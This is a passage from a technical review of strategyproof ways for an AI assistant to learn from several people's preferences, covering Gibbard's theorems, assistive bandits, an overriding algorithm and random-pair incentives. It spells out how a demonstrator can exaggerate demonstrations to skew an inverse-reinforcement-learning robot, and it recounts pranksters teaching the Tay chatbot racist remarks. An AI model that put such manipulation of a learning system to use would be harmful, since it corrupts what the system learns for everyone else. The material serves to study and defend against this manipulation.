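*Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) sets out the proof, which relies on an older theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow listed modest conditions for combining individual rankings into a group ranking, including that the group should respect a unanimous preference and that its ordering of two options should depend only on how each person orders those two. He showed that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets these conditions.

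Gibbard uses any truthful procedure with at least three outcomes to construct a group ranking. To compare two outcomes, he supposes that everybody moves both to the top of their ranking, keeping the two in the same order, and checks which one the procedure selects. Because the procedure is truthful, the group ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it must have a dictator. That person is also a dictator in the original procedure.

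### Adding chance

Lotteries widen the choice of truthful rules only slightly. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that any truthful rule that uses people's rankings to set a lottery is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, where only one person's ballot affects the result, and *duple* rules, where only two fixed options can win. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from ballots to actions of any sort, provided everyone has a dominant strategy.

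For example, the assistant could pick one person at random and order that person's favourite dish. Nobody gains by naming a dish other than their favourite, because their answer matters only if they are picked. The assistant could also pick two dishes at random and hold a majority vote between them.

Gibbard considered such schemes unattractive, and Dana and Omar's case shows why. Drawing a name gives them curry or fish with equal chance, although both would rather have soup for certain. Drawing two dishes can leave people choosing between options they all dislike. Gibbard showed that, with at least three options, a truthful scheme that never selects an option everyone ranks below the same alternative must work by drawing a name. If the scheme must also never settle on a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery, the same person must always decide.

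Conitzer and Walsh take a milder view and find some of these schemes perhaps not entirely unreasonable. For instance, a unilateral rule can use more than the person's favourite. The harmonic lottery does this and is truthful, because it amounts to drawing either any dish at random or a person and then one of their dishes, with higher-ranked dishes more likely. This helps an assistant that can collect ballots, but one that only watches people act has no ranking to put into the lottery.

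Gibbard's later theorem covers such an assistant too. Both 2020 papers by Fickinger and colleagues treat a demonstration as a person's action and the assistant's later behaviour as the outcome. There are finitely many possible demonstrations, so the theorem applies when people care only about what the assistant does afterwards. Any truthful way of learning from several demonstrators must then, on each occasion, either follow one of them or allow only two plans. The theorem covers demonstrations that remain someone's dominant choice when their utilities change slightly.

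### Ways around the theorems

The theorems show that opportunities to lie exist, but not how often people find them. Vlek notes that ignorance or integrity may keep people honest. Ignorance probably does more to keep people honest in a national election than in the choice of an office lunch, because colleagues who eat together every day know one another's tastes and can see how the assistant responds.

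Conitzer and Walsh also acknowledge an argument that strategic voting does little harm. They answer that a popular option can lose just because people expect it to, and that nobody can tell afterwards how popular it was. This loss of information is a lasting problem for an assistant that reuses what it has learned. Strategic voting also favours people who know how the rule works, and it wastes effort.

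For some kinds of preferences, the assistant can use a rule under which nobody gains by lying. Suppose the dishes lie on a scale of spiciness, and each person likes a dish less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of people, the assistant can line up everyone's favourites and order the middle one. Someone who finds that dish too spicy cannot get a milder one by claiming to prefer blander food than they do, because the middle favourite stays the same. Claiming to prefer spicier food could only make the order spicier. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that this helps a robot that learns from demonstrations, because reward functions for real tasks often have several peaks.

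Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, instead weakens the requirement that nobody can gain by lying, applying it only to people whose utilities belong to a chosen set. If everyone in that set values their favourite far above everything else, a rule can meet this weaker requirement and still choose an option with certainty when nearly everyone ranks it first.

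People may also be unable to work out a useful lie. As Conitzer and Walsh recount, Bartholdi and co-authors began studying this possibility in 1989. Under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest option in each round and passes its votes on, finding a lie that works is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Under the Borda count, it is easy when the other ballots are known. The liar ranks the option they want to win first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that still lets the first one win. If no option fits in some place, no lie can make the first one win.

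### Exaggerating for a robot

Fickinger and colleagues found that a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations is also easy to manipulate. These methods use *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot watches what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. The robot describes each situation by a few numbers called features, such as whether it is in the kitchen, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Adding up each feature over a whole demonstration gives the *feature count*.

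It also assumes that people choose whole demonstrations according to the noisy-choice formula. Under these assumptions, a robot that behaves according to the weights that best explain all the demonstrations together has an expected feature count equal to the average of the demonstrators' feature counts. Anyone who can shift that average can therefore shift the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the office has a cleaning robot that works for 40 minutes and learns how to divide its time between the kitchen and the desks. Dana wants it to spend 30 minutes in the kitchen, and Omar wants 10. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot spends 20 minutes there. To get her 30 minutes, Dana would have to demonstrate the following, where N is the number of demonstrators:

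feature count to show = N × (feature count wanted) − (sum of the others' feature counts)

For Dana this is 2 × 30 − 10 = 50 minutes. She has only 40, so she cleans only the kitchen, and the robot then spends 25 minutes there. If Omar sees what she did, his best response is to clean only the desks, which brings the robot's time in the kitchen back to 20 minutes. Both have now misrepresented what they want in their demonstrations, and neither has gained. If Dana knows the trick and Omar doesn't, she gains at his expense.

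In a realistic setting, a demonstrator cannot choose a feature count directly, because it has to come from a path they can take. Fickinger and colleagues therefore work with how often the demonstrator is in each place and takes each action at each step. These frequencies obey linear constraints, since whoever arrives somewhere at one step must leave from there at the next. Finding the reachable feature count closest to the desired one is then a least-squares problem with linear constraints. A computer can solve it in polynomial time (the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) and then quickly read off a path from the solution.

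The attacker must know what the others have demonstrated, and targets a feature count rather than the robot's final behaviour directly. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues therefore describe the solution as an approximate best response, which is still enough to show that honesty can be a mistake.

They tested the attack with two simulated people on a five-by-six grid, with demonstrations of 40 steps each. One person gave the three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the partner cared only about the first feature, this person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the partner cared only about the third, the solver found a better demonstration than the honest one. This person's best demonstration depended on the partner, so the method gave them no dominant strategy. Two simulated people on one small grid cannot show how often real demonstrators would have such an opportunity,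 though the later paper reports that the solver found its answers very quickly.

Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from what people wrote to it. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by giving it extreme examples, as Dana did when she cleaned only the kitchen.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

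The attack assumes that Dana doesn't mind spending 40 minutes in the kitchen. If demonstrating is part of her own work, she also has to live with the result. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement *collegial* when people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions, and they propose using such arrangements to keep demonstrations honest. Each person then maximises:

λ × (utility of the demonstration) + (expected utility of the assistant's later action)

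The *demonstration weight*, λ (lambda), measures how much the person cares about the direct result of the demonstration relative to what the assistant does afterwards. At λ = 0, demonstrating is the same as voting, and Gibbard's theorems apply in full.

Suppose each person makes one choice and utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who demonstrates anything other than a favourite loses at least 1 unit of utility, and this loss counts λ times. The most they can gain from the assistant's later action is M, so lying never helps them if λ is greater than M. For utilities that are not whole numbers, let γ (gamma) be the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next-best action. A person who lies then loses at least λ × γ, so honesty is always best when λ is greater than M/γ. For Dana and Omar, whose favourites are worth 0.6 and second choices 0.4, the bound is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

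Above this bound, every mechanism is truthful, even a badly designed one. If the assistant ordered whichever dish the fewest people had picked, Dana would still pick the curry. Someone with two equal favourites could choose between them strategically, but either choice would be honest.

The bound has two weaknesses. It grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so if Dana valued curry at 0.51 and soup at 0.49, λ would have to exceed 25.5. Fickinger and colleagues also state the bound in terms of the reward for a single step. Over a plan of T steps, the assistant's later behaviour could be worth up to T × M to someone, while a lie might still reduce their reward by only one small gap, so long tasks would need a larger weight.

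One way to raise the weight is to let people act for themselves more often before the assistant takes over. The earlier paper analyses an assistant that gives each person T turns, records the option each person picked most often, and then acts once on the option most people favoured. To change her recorded favourite, Dana would have to pick something else in at least half of her turns. With a gap of 0.2, she would lose at least 0.1 × T and could gain at most 0.6, so she has no reason to lie if T is more than 6.

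If this has to hold for long, people must make many choices themselves. Dana and Omar would each have to choose more than 1,500 lunches before the assistant could order 250, so it would be of little use to them.

### How much a smaller weight helps

The bound covers every possible mechanism, so a particular mechanism may need much less. Fickinger and colleagues work out the case of three people and three options, where the assistant takes the option that most people demonstrated and breaks ties at random.

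Dana's utilities for the three dishes, from her favourite to her least favourite, are u1, u2 and u3, and they add up to 1. If her two colleagues pick the same dish, her pick cannot change the result. If one of them picks her favourite, she makes it win by picking it too. She can gain from lying only when one colleague picks her second choice and the other picks her third.

If she honestly picks her favourite in that case, the result is a three-way tie, and the assistant's order is worth (u1 + u2 + u3)/3 = 1/3 to her on average. Adding her own meal gives λ × u1 + 1/3. If she picks her second choice instead, it wins, and she gets λ × u2 from her own meal and u2 from the assistant's order. Lying therefore pays when:

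(1 + λ) × u2 − λ × u1 > 1/3

With utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, Dana would lie at λ = 0, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. She no longer gains by lying once λ reaches 1/3, which is a ninth of the weight the general bound requires.

The share of all possible utilities for which lying can pay follows from some geometry. The utilities with u1 ≥ u2 ≥ u3 form a triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The left side of the condition minus the right is −(λ + 1/3) at the first corner, 1/6 at the second and 0 at the third. The boundary is therefore a straight line from the third corner to the opposite side, where it cuts off this fraction of the side, measured from the second corner:

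(1/6) / (1/6 + λ + 1/3) = 1 / (3(1 + 2λ))

A line through a corner of a triangle divides the area and the opposite side in the same proportion, so this fraction is also the manipulable share of all utilities.

| Demonstration weight (λ) | Share of utilities for which lying can pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 1 | 1/9 (11%) |
| 3 | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 10 | 1/63 (1.6%) |
| 100 | 1/603 (0.17%) |

The later paper gives the same figures for weights of 0 and 1. The earlier paper gives 1/9 as the share that is manipulable by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it, but the shares for announcing and demonstrating differ by 2/9.

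The share never reaches zero, but the remaining lies do less to distort the assistant's picture of what people like. Rearranging the condition shows that a person can gain from lying only if their top two options differ by less than 1/(6λ). At λ = 10 that is about 0.017, so anyone who still lies is naming a dish they like almost as much as their favourite.

The gridworld in the later paper required a much larger weight. One simulated person was always honest, while the other chose strategically. The strategic person became honest only when the weight on their own demonstration was above about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly. This number is not on the same scale as the bound M/γ, because the solver weighs the demonstrator's reward against a squared distance between feature counts. Still, the result suggests that a modest penalty for lying may not be enough to keep people honest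 when they can adjust many steps of a demonstration.

Whether people have enough at stake to give honest demonstrations depends on where the assistant collects them. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, because people face consequences for posting abuse there. This is plausible but untested. Dana eats the lunch she picks, so she has a reason to pick honestly. Paid raters who compare a model's answers usually bear few consequences of their choices, so keeping them honest takes other means, such as payments or voting rules.

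### What honest demonstrations leave out

A high weight makes Dana behave as if nobody were learning from her, which removes her incentive to lie but also her incentive to teach. In the example with paperclips and staples, someone who cared mainly about their own output would have made two staples, and the robot would have made the wrong mix.

Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations reveal only one peak of a person's reward function, so even when Dana and Omar both choose honestly, the assistant still doesn't know how much they value the soup. If it asks them to rank the rest of the menu, they can lie about the soup without consequence, because neither ever has to eat a second choice.

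## Overriding repeated actions so that people show their next-best choice

Dana would have a reason to tell the truth about the soup if she sometimes had to eat it. An assistant that can decline her lunch requests can arrange that. It carries out her first request for curry and declines the second, so to get lunch she has to ask for a dish she hasn't had yet, and she may as well ask for the one she likes next best. Fickinger and colleagues developed an algorithm based on this idea in the later of their two 2020 papers. In their earlier paper on the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues studied an assistant with the same power over one person's requests, but it used that power to help the person find out what they like.

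### The assistive bandit

In the standard *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing the average reward of each. Chan and colleagues divide the player's role between a person and an assistant. In each round, the person requests an option, the assistant executes either that option or a different one, and the person sees the reward. The assistant never sees the rewards, so it learns about the options only from the person's requests.

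An assistant that copies a person's most frequent request can make an early mistake permanent. Chan and colleagues proved that the assistant can avoid this by executing each option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise copying the most frequent request. The loss per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the person most often requests the option with the highest average reward so far.

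People who choose badly alone can be easier to help than people who choose well. Suppose every reward is 1 or 0, and a person asks again for the option they last received if it gave 1, and otherwise asks for a different one at random. Someone who plays this way alone never stops picking bad options. But each request shows whether the last reward was 1 or 0, so an assistant that knows the habit can do as well as the best player who sees every reward. Chan and colleagues also proved that the requests must convey a minimum amount of information. An assistant needs about 5 bits from them to choose the best of 100 options nine times out of ten.

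In Chan and colleagues' simulations, which had four options and 50 rounds, the assistant was a neural network trained by trial and error. The assistant reduced losses for all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. The person with the habit just described lost 3.5 units over the 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 that the best unassisted player lost. But the assistant had to know how the person learned. A simulated person who usually picked the best option so far, with an occasional random choice, gained 2.1 units from a well-informed assistant. The same person lost almost 4 units when the assistant assumed they already knew their own tastes. Everyone in these experiments was simulated, whereas *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) paired real people with bandit-playing algorithms.

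When the assistant might not execute a request, a person can use the request as a message with little consequence for themselves. When Chan and colleagues made the assistant execute every request it saw, habits that worked mainly as messages became less useful. Messages with little consequence are helpful when the assistant serves one person, but Dana and Omar want different things, so either could also use them to lie. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the assistant execute each action the first time a person chooses it.

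### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm serves n principals who choose among m actions:

1. Give each principal a list of all m actions, and give every action a score of zero.
2. In round t, let each principal in turn choose any action.
3. If the action is still on that principal's list, execute it, add 1/t to its score and strike it off the list. Otherwise do nothing.
4. After everyone has chosen, stop with probability 1 − 2^(−1/m) and select one of the m actions uniformly at random.
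5. If the process has not stopped after round m, select an action with probability proportional to its score.

The assistant overrides only repeated requests. If Dana asks for something on the menu that nobody in the office has ever ordered, the assistant orders it. Each person has a separate list, so Dana and Omar can each have the soup once.

The process gets through any one round with probability 2^(−1/m), and so through all m rounds with probability 2^(−1), or one half. With three dishes, the chance of stopping after each round is 20.6%. This is what an honest run looks like when Dana's utilities for curry, soup and fish are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Omar's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6:

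| Round | Dana eats | Omar eats | Points for each dish chosen | Chance that the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | Fish | 1 | 20.6% |
| 2 | Soup | Soup | 1/2 | 16.4% |
| 3 | Fish | Curry | 1/3 | 13.0% |

In the remaining 50% of cases, the assistant picks a dish at random, with probability proportional to its score. If people act honestly, the result is the harmonic lottery of Boutilier and colleagues, and the same bound on distortion applies.

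In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues gave the wrong probability for the random draw in step 4. They used 2^(−1/m), which is the probability of continuing rather than stopping. With that number, a run with three dishes would reach the scored lottery less than 1% of the time, and the rankings would hardly affect the result. The later paper gives the correct probability.

### Why the best dish comes first

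If Dana asks for a new dish in each round and all three rounds take place, she eats the same three dishes whatever the order, so she needs a reason to start with the curry. Fickinger and colleagues point to discounting, the tendency to value a reward now more than the same reward later. If each round of delay reduces a meal's value by a tenth, the order curry, soup, fish is worth 0.96 to her, and the order soup, curry, fish is worth 0.94.

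The algorithm gives her two further reasons to choose the curry before the soup, which would hold even if she had unlimited patience. First, the process may stop before she gets to her later choices, so her lunches during the trial are worth 0.92 on average if she starts with the curry and 0.88 if she starts with the soup. Second, early rounds carry more points. If she swaps the two, soup gets a whole point and curry only half a point, which lowers the value of the scored lottery to her from 0.327 to 0.300.

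### Why Gibbard's theorem allows it

Fickinger and colleagues introduce the algorithm just after showing how demonstrations with real consequences avoid the restrictions of Gibbard's 1978 theorem. Honest play produces the harmonic lottery, which is allowed even under those restrictions because it is a random mixture of one-person rules.

That depends on everyone giving the same number of points. Someone who names every dish gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 points in total, whatever the order, so Dana cannot change how much Omar's choices count. She can only decide which dishes get more of her points, and she wants her favourite to have the most points and her least favourite the fewest.

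To keep people's choices honest, the assistant has to limit how it uses what it learns from them. After an honest run, it knows both rankings and can see that soup is second on each. But if it ordered soup on that basis, and Dana cared mostly about curry, she would have had a reason to leave soup until last.

### What Dana and Omar get

The final scores are 4/3 for curry, 1 for soup and 4/3 for fish, which add up to 11/3. The scored lottery therefore selects curry with probability 4/11, soup with 3/11 and fish with 4/11. Its expected welfare is:

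(4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 11 = 0.655

The uniform draw has an expected welfare of 0.667. Each applies half the time, which gives 0.66 overall. Soup gives 0.8, and plurality, which would pick curry or fish, gives 0.6.

The uniform draw does slightly better than the lottery based on the rankings. Although the assistant has found the compromise, the lottery picks it only 27% of the time, less often than the uniform draw would. This is because two second places earn 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 point, while a first and a last place earn 1 + 1/3. As a precaution, a second place earns only half as many points as a first, since Dana and Omar might care only about their favourites. In that case, the whole procedure has an expected welfare of 0.70 out of a possible 1. Its advantage over plurality in this office is small and comes partly from the uniform draw, which needs no information.

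### A flaw in the printed algorithm

The case for honesty above assumes that Dana chooses something new in every round, but step 2 lets her choose any action, including one she has already had. By round 3, fish is the only dish on her list. If she asks for it, she eats a lunch worth nothing to her and adds 1/3 to its score. If she asks for curry again, the assistant declines, she gets no lunch, which is also worth nothing, and the fish gets no points from her. The calculation of what she gains is this reference's own:

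| Dana's request in round 3 | Curry's score | Soup's score | Fish's score | Value of the scored lottery to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish (honest) | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 0.327 |
| Curry again | 4/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.360 |

In the second row, the scores add up to 10/3, so the lottery selects curry with probability 0.4 and soup with probability 0.3. Her expected value is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36. The trick works whatever Omar does, because taking points away from her worst dish makes every other dish more likely. If the scores decide only one shared lunch, she would give up the trick only if the fish were worth more than about 0.024 to her as a meal.

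Dana gains because she changes the weight of Omar's choices as well as her own. When she withholds a third of a point, his share of all the points rises from 50% to 55%. The lottery is no longer a fixed mixture of one-person rules, so by Gibbard's theorem it cannot be truthful.

In this example the trick does no harm. If Omar does the same, each dish has a score of 1 and the lottery is worth 0.333 to each of them, slightly more than if both had been honest. The assistant can still work out their rankings, because each left out only one dish.

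The method loses more when preferences are strong. Suppose Dana's utilities are 0.9 for curry, 0.1 for soup and 0 for fish, and Omar is honest. The scored lottery is then worth 0.355 to her if she names all three dishes and 0.441 if she names only the curry. Naming only the curry means missing one bowl of soup, worth 0.1, which is a small loss if the assistant will repeat the final order for months. The assistant then never learns that she prefers soup to fish.

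A small change removes the gain. At the end of round m, the assistant adds up the points that Dana did not award and shares them equally among the dishes she never had. In the first example, her missing 1/3 goes to the fish, and the lottery is worth 0.327 to her again. In the second, soup and fish each get (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 5/12 of a point from her, and the lottery is worth 0.352 to her, less than the 0.355 she gets by being honest.

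The repair works for any number of dishes. Dana now always hands out the same total number of points, so she cares only about which dishes get more of them. She cannot improve on giving the most points to her best dish, the next most to her second best and so on by averaging some of those amounts together. If the assistant instead drew a person first and then one of the dishes they had named, Dana could name only the curry and be sure of getting it whenever she was drawn.

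Even without the repair, the distortion bound is still of order √(m log m) if everyone responds as well as possible to what the others do. Dana gains by leaving out a dish only if it is worth no more to her than the scored lottery. Summed over all principals, the part of any action's welfare missing from its score is therefore at most the expected welfare of that lottery. So either the scored lottery achieves at least half the best possible welfare, or the best action's score is at least half its welfare, in which case the original proof still works with a larger constant. The flaw therefore weakens the claim about welfare less than the claim that people will reveal their full rankings.

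### What the procedure costs

Each person has to experience the less-preferred options they choose. Dana gets 1.0 unit of utility from three trial lunches, whereas three curries would have given her 1.8. Allowing for early stops, she and Omar together lose about 1.07 units on average compared with eating their favourites. The final order is worth about 0.06 units more per lunch than plurality's, so they would need around 18 shared lunches to recover the loss.

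The model gives every action a utility of zero or more, so executing an action is never worse than doing nothing. A disappointing lunch does little harm, but a robot that steers a vehicle or handles tools can do damage, and people asked what it should do next would often choose nothing. The repair helps a little, because the assistant can credit the last dish on each list without executing it. The assistant can also let Dana refuse earlier, but then it can't tell which of the dishes she refused is worse.

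The number of trials is a harder problem. With five people and 100 actions, the assistant may have to execute 500 choices before it can draw by score. On a menu as short as Dana's, the trials are manageable, but the harmonic lottery's guarantee is no better there than that of ordering at random, which requires no trials. The better argument for using the procedure on a short menu would be that it does well on average, but Fickinger and colleagues don't make it.

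*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) also notes that the harmonic lottery's distortion has no upper limit when people's losses are distances, as when they choose a place to meet. The paper proposes a truncated version that keeps the loss close to three times the minimum in that setting, while its distortion in the ordinary setting is only slightly worse than the best possible.

People's errors matter more here than when an assistant watches them for months, because they get only one successful request for each dish and the assistant cannot average the errors away. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 5, the assistant records Dana's true ranking in only 62% of runs (71% for curry first, times 88% for soup before fish). The override also makes someone who is still learning what they like try everything once, much as Chan and colleagues' assistant would, but they award each dish its points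 before they taste it.

The most serious objection is that the assistant could ask for written rankings instead. If it puts Dana's and Omar's rankings into the harmonic lottery, honesty is just as safe and nobody has to eat the fish. Secret ballots also make deals harder, because Dana and Omar can't see whether the other keeps the bargain, as they can when they eat together. Suppose both care almost entirely about their favourites, with utilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. If each agrees to rank the other's favourite second, the lottery's value rises from 0.355 to 0.386 for both.

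Actions have one advantage over ballots, which is that they give people more reason to take care. With two principals, Dana loses about 0.014 units on average if she swaps curry and soup on a ballot. In an office of 100 people she would lose less than 0.0003, because her points are such a small part of the total. If she has to eat what she picks, she loses a further 0.04 from the swap, however many colleagues she has. A careless or mischievous person might ignore the loss from the ballot but notice the loss from eating a meal they like less.

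Overriding therefore makes sense only where people can show the assistant what they want but cannot easily list it, as when several people take turns steering a robot by remote control. Fickinger and colleagues had such a setting in mind in their earlier paper. Once the possible actions have names or pictures that everyone understands, a ballot takes less effort.

### How others received it

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the earlier paper in 2020 in issue #110 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He took its main insight to be that assistants need people to compare alternatives as well as name the best one, and that it is hard to design mechanisms that give them a reason to do so. He was doubtful about overriding as a mechanism because he found it "rather unusual to imagine the agent overriding a human", and he expected designers to get the comparisons in some other way.

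A reader commented that overriding might work in the video game Minecraft, in simulations or with a robot in a safe environment. According to the reply, it was indeed feasible in some environments, and more plausible if it happened only during training. The objection was that an AI system should keep learning and combining people's values after training, and that a very capable system was unlikely to do so by asking people for actions and sometimes refusing to carry them out.

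I think each side is right about part of the problem. In a simulation, bad actions have no real consequences, and a person may not mind if the game declines a move. But the person also has much less reason to choose carefully, and that reason is the procedure's main advantage over a ballot. Someone who would hate the fish at lunch may happily order it in a simulated canteen. The points still reward an honest ranking, but a ballot could collect honest rankings too.

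No published use or test of the overriding algorithm appears to exist, with real people or in simulation. The experiments in the two 2020 papers cover only manipulation by demonstrators and the effect of giving demonstrations more weight. Fickinger and colleagues posted the later paper on 29 December 2020 and do not appear to have revised it, so the gap in step 2 remains in the printed version.

The assistive bandit received slightly more follow-up work. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended it to people who avoid risk more than they should, and let the robot see the payoffs. The paper includes only a brief evaluation. Lawrence Chan, the first author of the original bandit paper, concluded in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that nobody in AI safety had really built on it. He thinks assistance games were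 too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, developers had settled on a cruder method: training a model to predict people's preferences, then using that model to train the AI system, with no person acting alongside the system. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan adds that the bandit setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and that an application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

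## Withholding options and drawing one comparison at random

Experimental economists have an easier way to make Dana's second choice matter to her. She ranks the whole menu, then the assistant draws two dishes at random and she gets whichever she ranked higher. This takes a single lunch, and she never has to eat the dish she put last.

Curry, soup and fish make three pairs, and each comes up a third of the time. Dana's utilities are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

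| Pair drawn | Honest ranking | Soup and fish swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and soup | Curry, 0.6 | Curry, 0.6 |
| Curry and fish | Curry, 0.6 | Curry, 0.6 |
| Soup and fish | Soup, 0.4 | Fish, 0 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Swapping soup and fish in her ranking leaves her 0.13 worse off on average. If the assistant always served her first choice, she would get the curry with either ranking, so the swap would make her no worse off.

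Dana loses by taking part, because an honest ranking is worth 0.53 to her and ordering curry is worth 0.6. The assistant could hold the draw on one day in ten and serve curry on the others. That would cut her average loss from 0.067 to 0.007 per lunch, but it would also cut the penalty for a careless ranking to a tenth. She lost much more from overriding, since her three trial lunches were together worth 0.8 less than three curries.

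Long menus weaken the incentive to rank accurately. Ten dishes make 45 pairs, so two neighbouring dishes on Dana's list have a 1 in 45 chance of being drawn together. If her utilities fall in equal steps from 0.2 for the best dish to 0 for the worst, swapping two neighbours lowers her expected utility by 0.0005, while taking part lowers it by 0.06.

The assistant can give higher odds of being drawn to the pairs it is least sure about, provided it sets those odds before it sees Dana's ranking. If it read the ranking first and always drew her second and third choices, Dana would rank the curry second so that she got it every time.

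Overriding relies on impatience, early stops or falling points to make Dana ask for her favourite first. Random menus need none of these. Chance decides tomorrow's menu, so she gains nothing by saving the curry for later.

### Using the draw for a shared lunch

The assistant can use the same draw to order for the whole office. It picks a person at random, then a random pair of dishes, and orders the one that person ranked higher. Like the harmonic lottery, this method chooses at random among rules that each depend on only one person's ranking, so nobody gains by lying.

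With m dishes, the dish a person ranks kth wins m − k pairs, which is also its Borda score from that person. The procedure is therefore a lottery in which each dish's chance is proportional to its Borda total. In the office of five, the honest totals were 7 for soup, 6 for curry and 2 for fish, so their chances would be 7/15, 6/15 and 2/15.

Suppose the assistant keeps the ordinary Borda count for the shared lunch and uses the same rankings to choose each private lunch from a random pair. If only Dana lies, by moving soup to last place, curry and soup tie, and a coin toss between them raises the shared lunch's value to her from 0.4 to 0.5. She gains 0.1 on each shared lunch and loses 0.13 on each private one. To keep her honest, the assistant would need at least three private lunches for every four shared ones.

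### When paying for one choice is truthful

The random pair is a special case of random problem selection, in which a participant makes several decisions and the experimenter pays out on one of them at random. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved that this is essentially the only way to pay people that encourages truthful answers if the only assumption about them is statewise monotonicity, which means that a person always welcomes a better result in one possible case when the other cases stay the same. Each of Dana's answers affects the result only if its question is drawn, so an honest answer improves that case without changing the others.

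Paying people for every decision can give them a reason to lie about their preferences. An explainer from Ohio State University gives the example of repeated choices between a shoe and fruit. A single shoe is useless, but two can make a pair, so someone who expects to keep everything they choose may pick the shoe each time. Similarly, a person who hates risk may choose a risky stock over a safe treasury bill in every question, because a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe.

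Azrieli and colleagues show that paying for everything is still justified if there are no "complementarities at the top", which roughly means that a person's favourites from the separate questions also make up their favourite bundle. The overriding procedure needs a similar condition, because it carries out every new request. If Dana likes soup mainly as a change from curry, her request on the day after a curry is weak evidence of how she would choose between soup and fish in an ordinary week.

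Statewise monotonicity can fail as well. Suppose Dana prefers guaranteed soup to a 90% chance of curry because she likes to know what she is having for lunch. If this is one of twenty questions and only one will count, she won't know what she is having whichever answer she gives. She may then say she prefers the gamble, although she would choose the soup if this were the only question.

*Separated Decisions* reports that paying people for one randomly drawn choice produced truthful answers when each choice appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when related choices appeared together in a list. With separate screens, more people also switched back and forth between the two sides of the list. The paper attributes this inconsistency to their actual preferences. An assistant that asks its questions one at a time should therefore expect some answers that no ranking can fit.

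This method is more reliable when people rank plain dishes than when they choose between gambles. When Dana moves a better dish up her list, she raises her chance of getting it and lowers her chance of getting a worse one. Almost anyone would want that, however they feel about certainty.

### Why people still misrank

A truthful mechanism does not help much if people fail to see that honesty is best. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2015) tested this with 144 university students in groups of four. In each game, the players saw four money prizes worth different amounts between $0 and $1.25, and each player received a random priority score.

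In half of the groups, players submitted ranked lists. The computer went through the players in order of priority and gave each one the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In the other groups, players took turns in order of priority and picked from the prizes that remained. Under both procedures, the best strategy was to rank or pick prizes worth more money ahead of those worth less. Each group played ten rounds, and the instructions explained the rules without recommending a strategy.

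| Games that missed the result of error-free play | Ranked lists | Picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| All rounds | 36.1% | 7.2% |

Of the 720 lists, 209 (29%) contained an error, even though ranking four sums of money should be easy. The most common mistake, in 38 lists, was to put the second-largest prize first and the largest second. Players may have thought that a less ambitious first choice was more likely to succeed.

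According to Li, this is because the best strategy is *obvious* when people pick in turn. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where it departs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A player picking in turn can see that no pick beats the largest remaining prize, but a player who submits a ranked list has to consider what the others might take to work out that a false ranking never helps.

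Li found a similar gap in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding their true value, but they often don't realize this. When the price instead rose on a clock and bidders only had to decide when to drop out, the share of auctions ending within $2 of the theoretical price was 31 percentage points higher.

*Pick-an-Object Mechanisms* notes that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) questioned whether obviousness accounts for the difference. Part of it could arise because ranking four prizes takes more comparisons than finding the best one, so people have more chances to make mistakes. The stakes were also small, as neighbouring prizes could differ by only 25 cents.

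Larger stakes do not remove the problem. The National Resident Matching Program assigns new doctors in the United States to hospital training posts, using rankings from both sides. Its algorithm tries each applicant's first choice and, if that hospital rejects them, moves to the next on their list. A rejection does not harm an applicant's chances further down, so applicants almost never have a reason to rank a safer hospital above one they prefer. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Roth and Peranson used computational experiments to estimate that an applicant has about a one in 10,000 chance of gaining from a false list, and the programme advises everyone to rank honestly.

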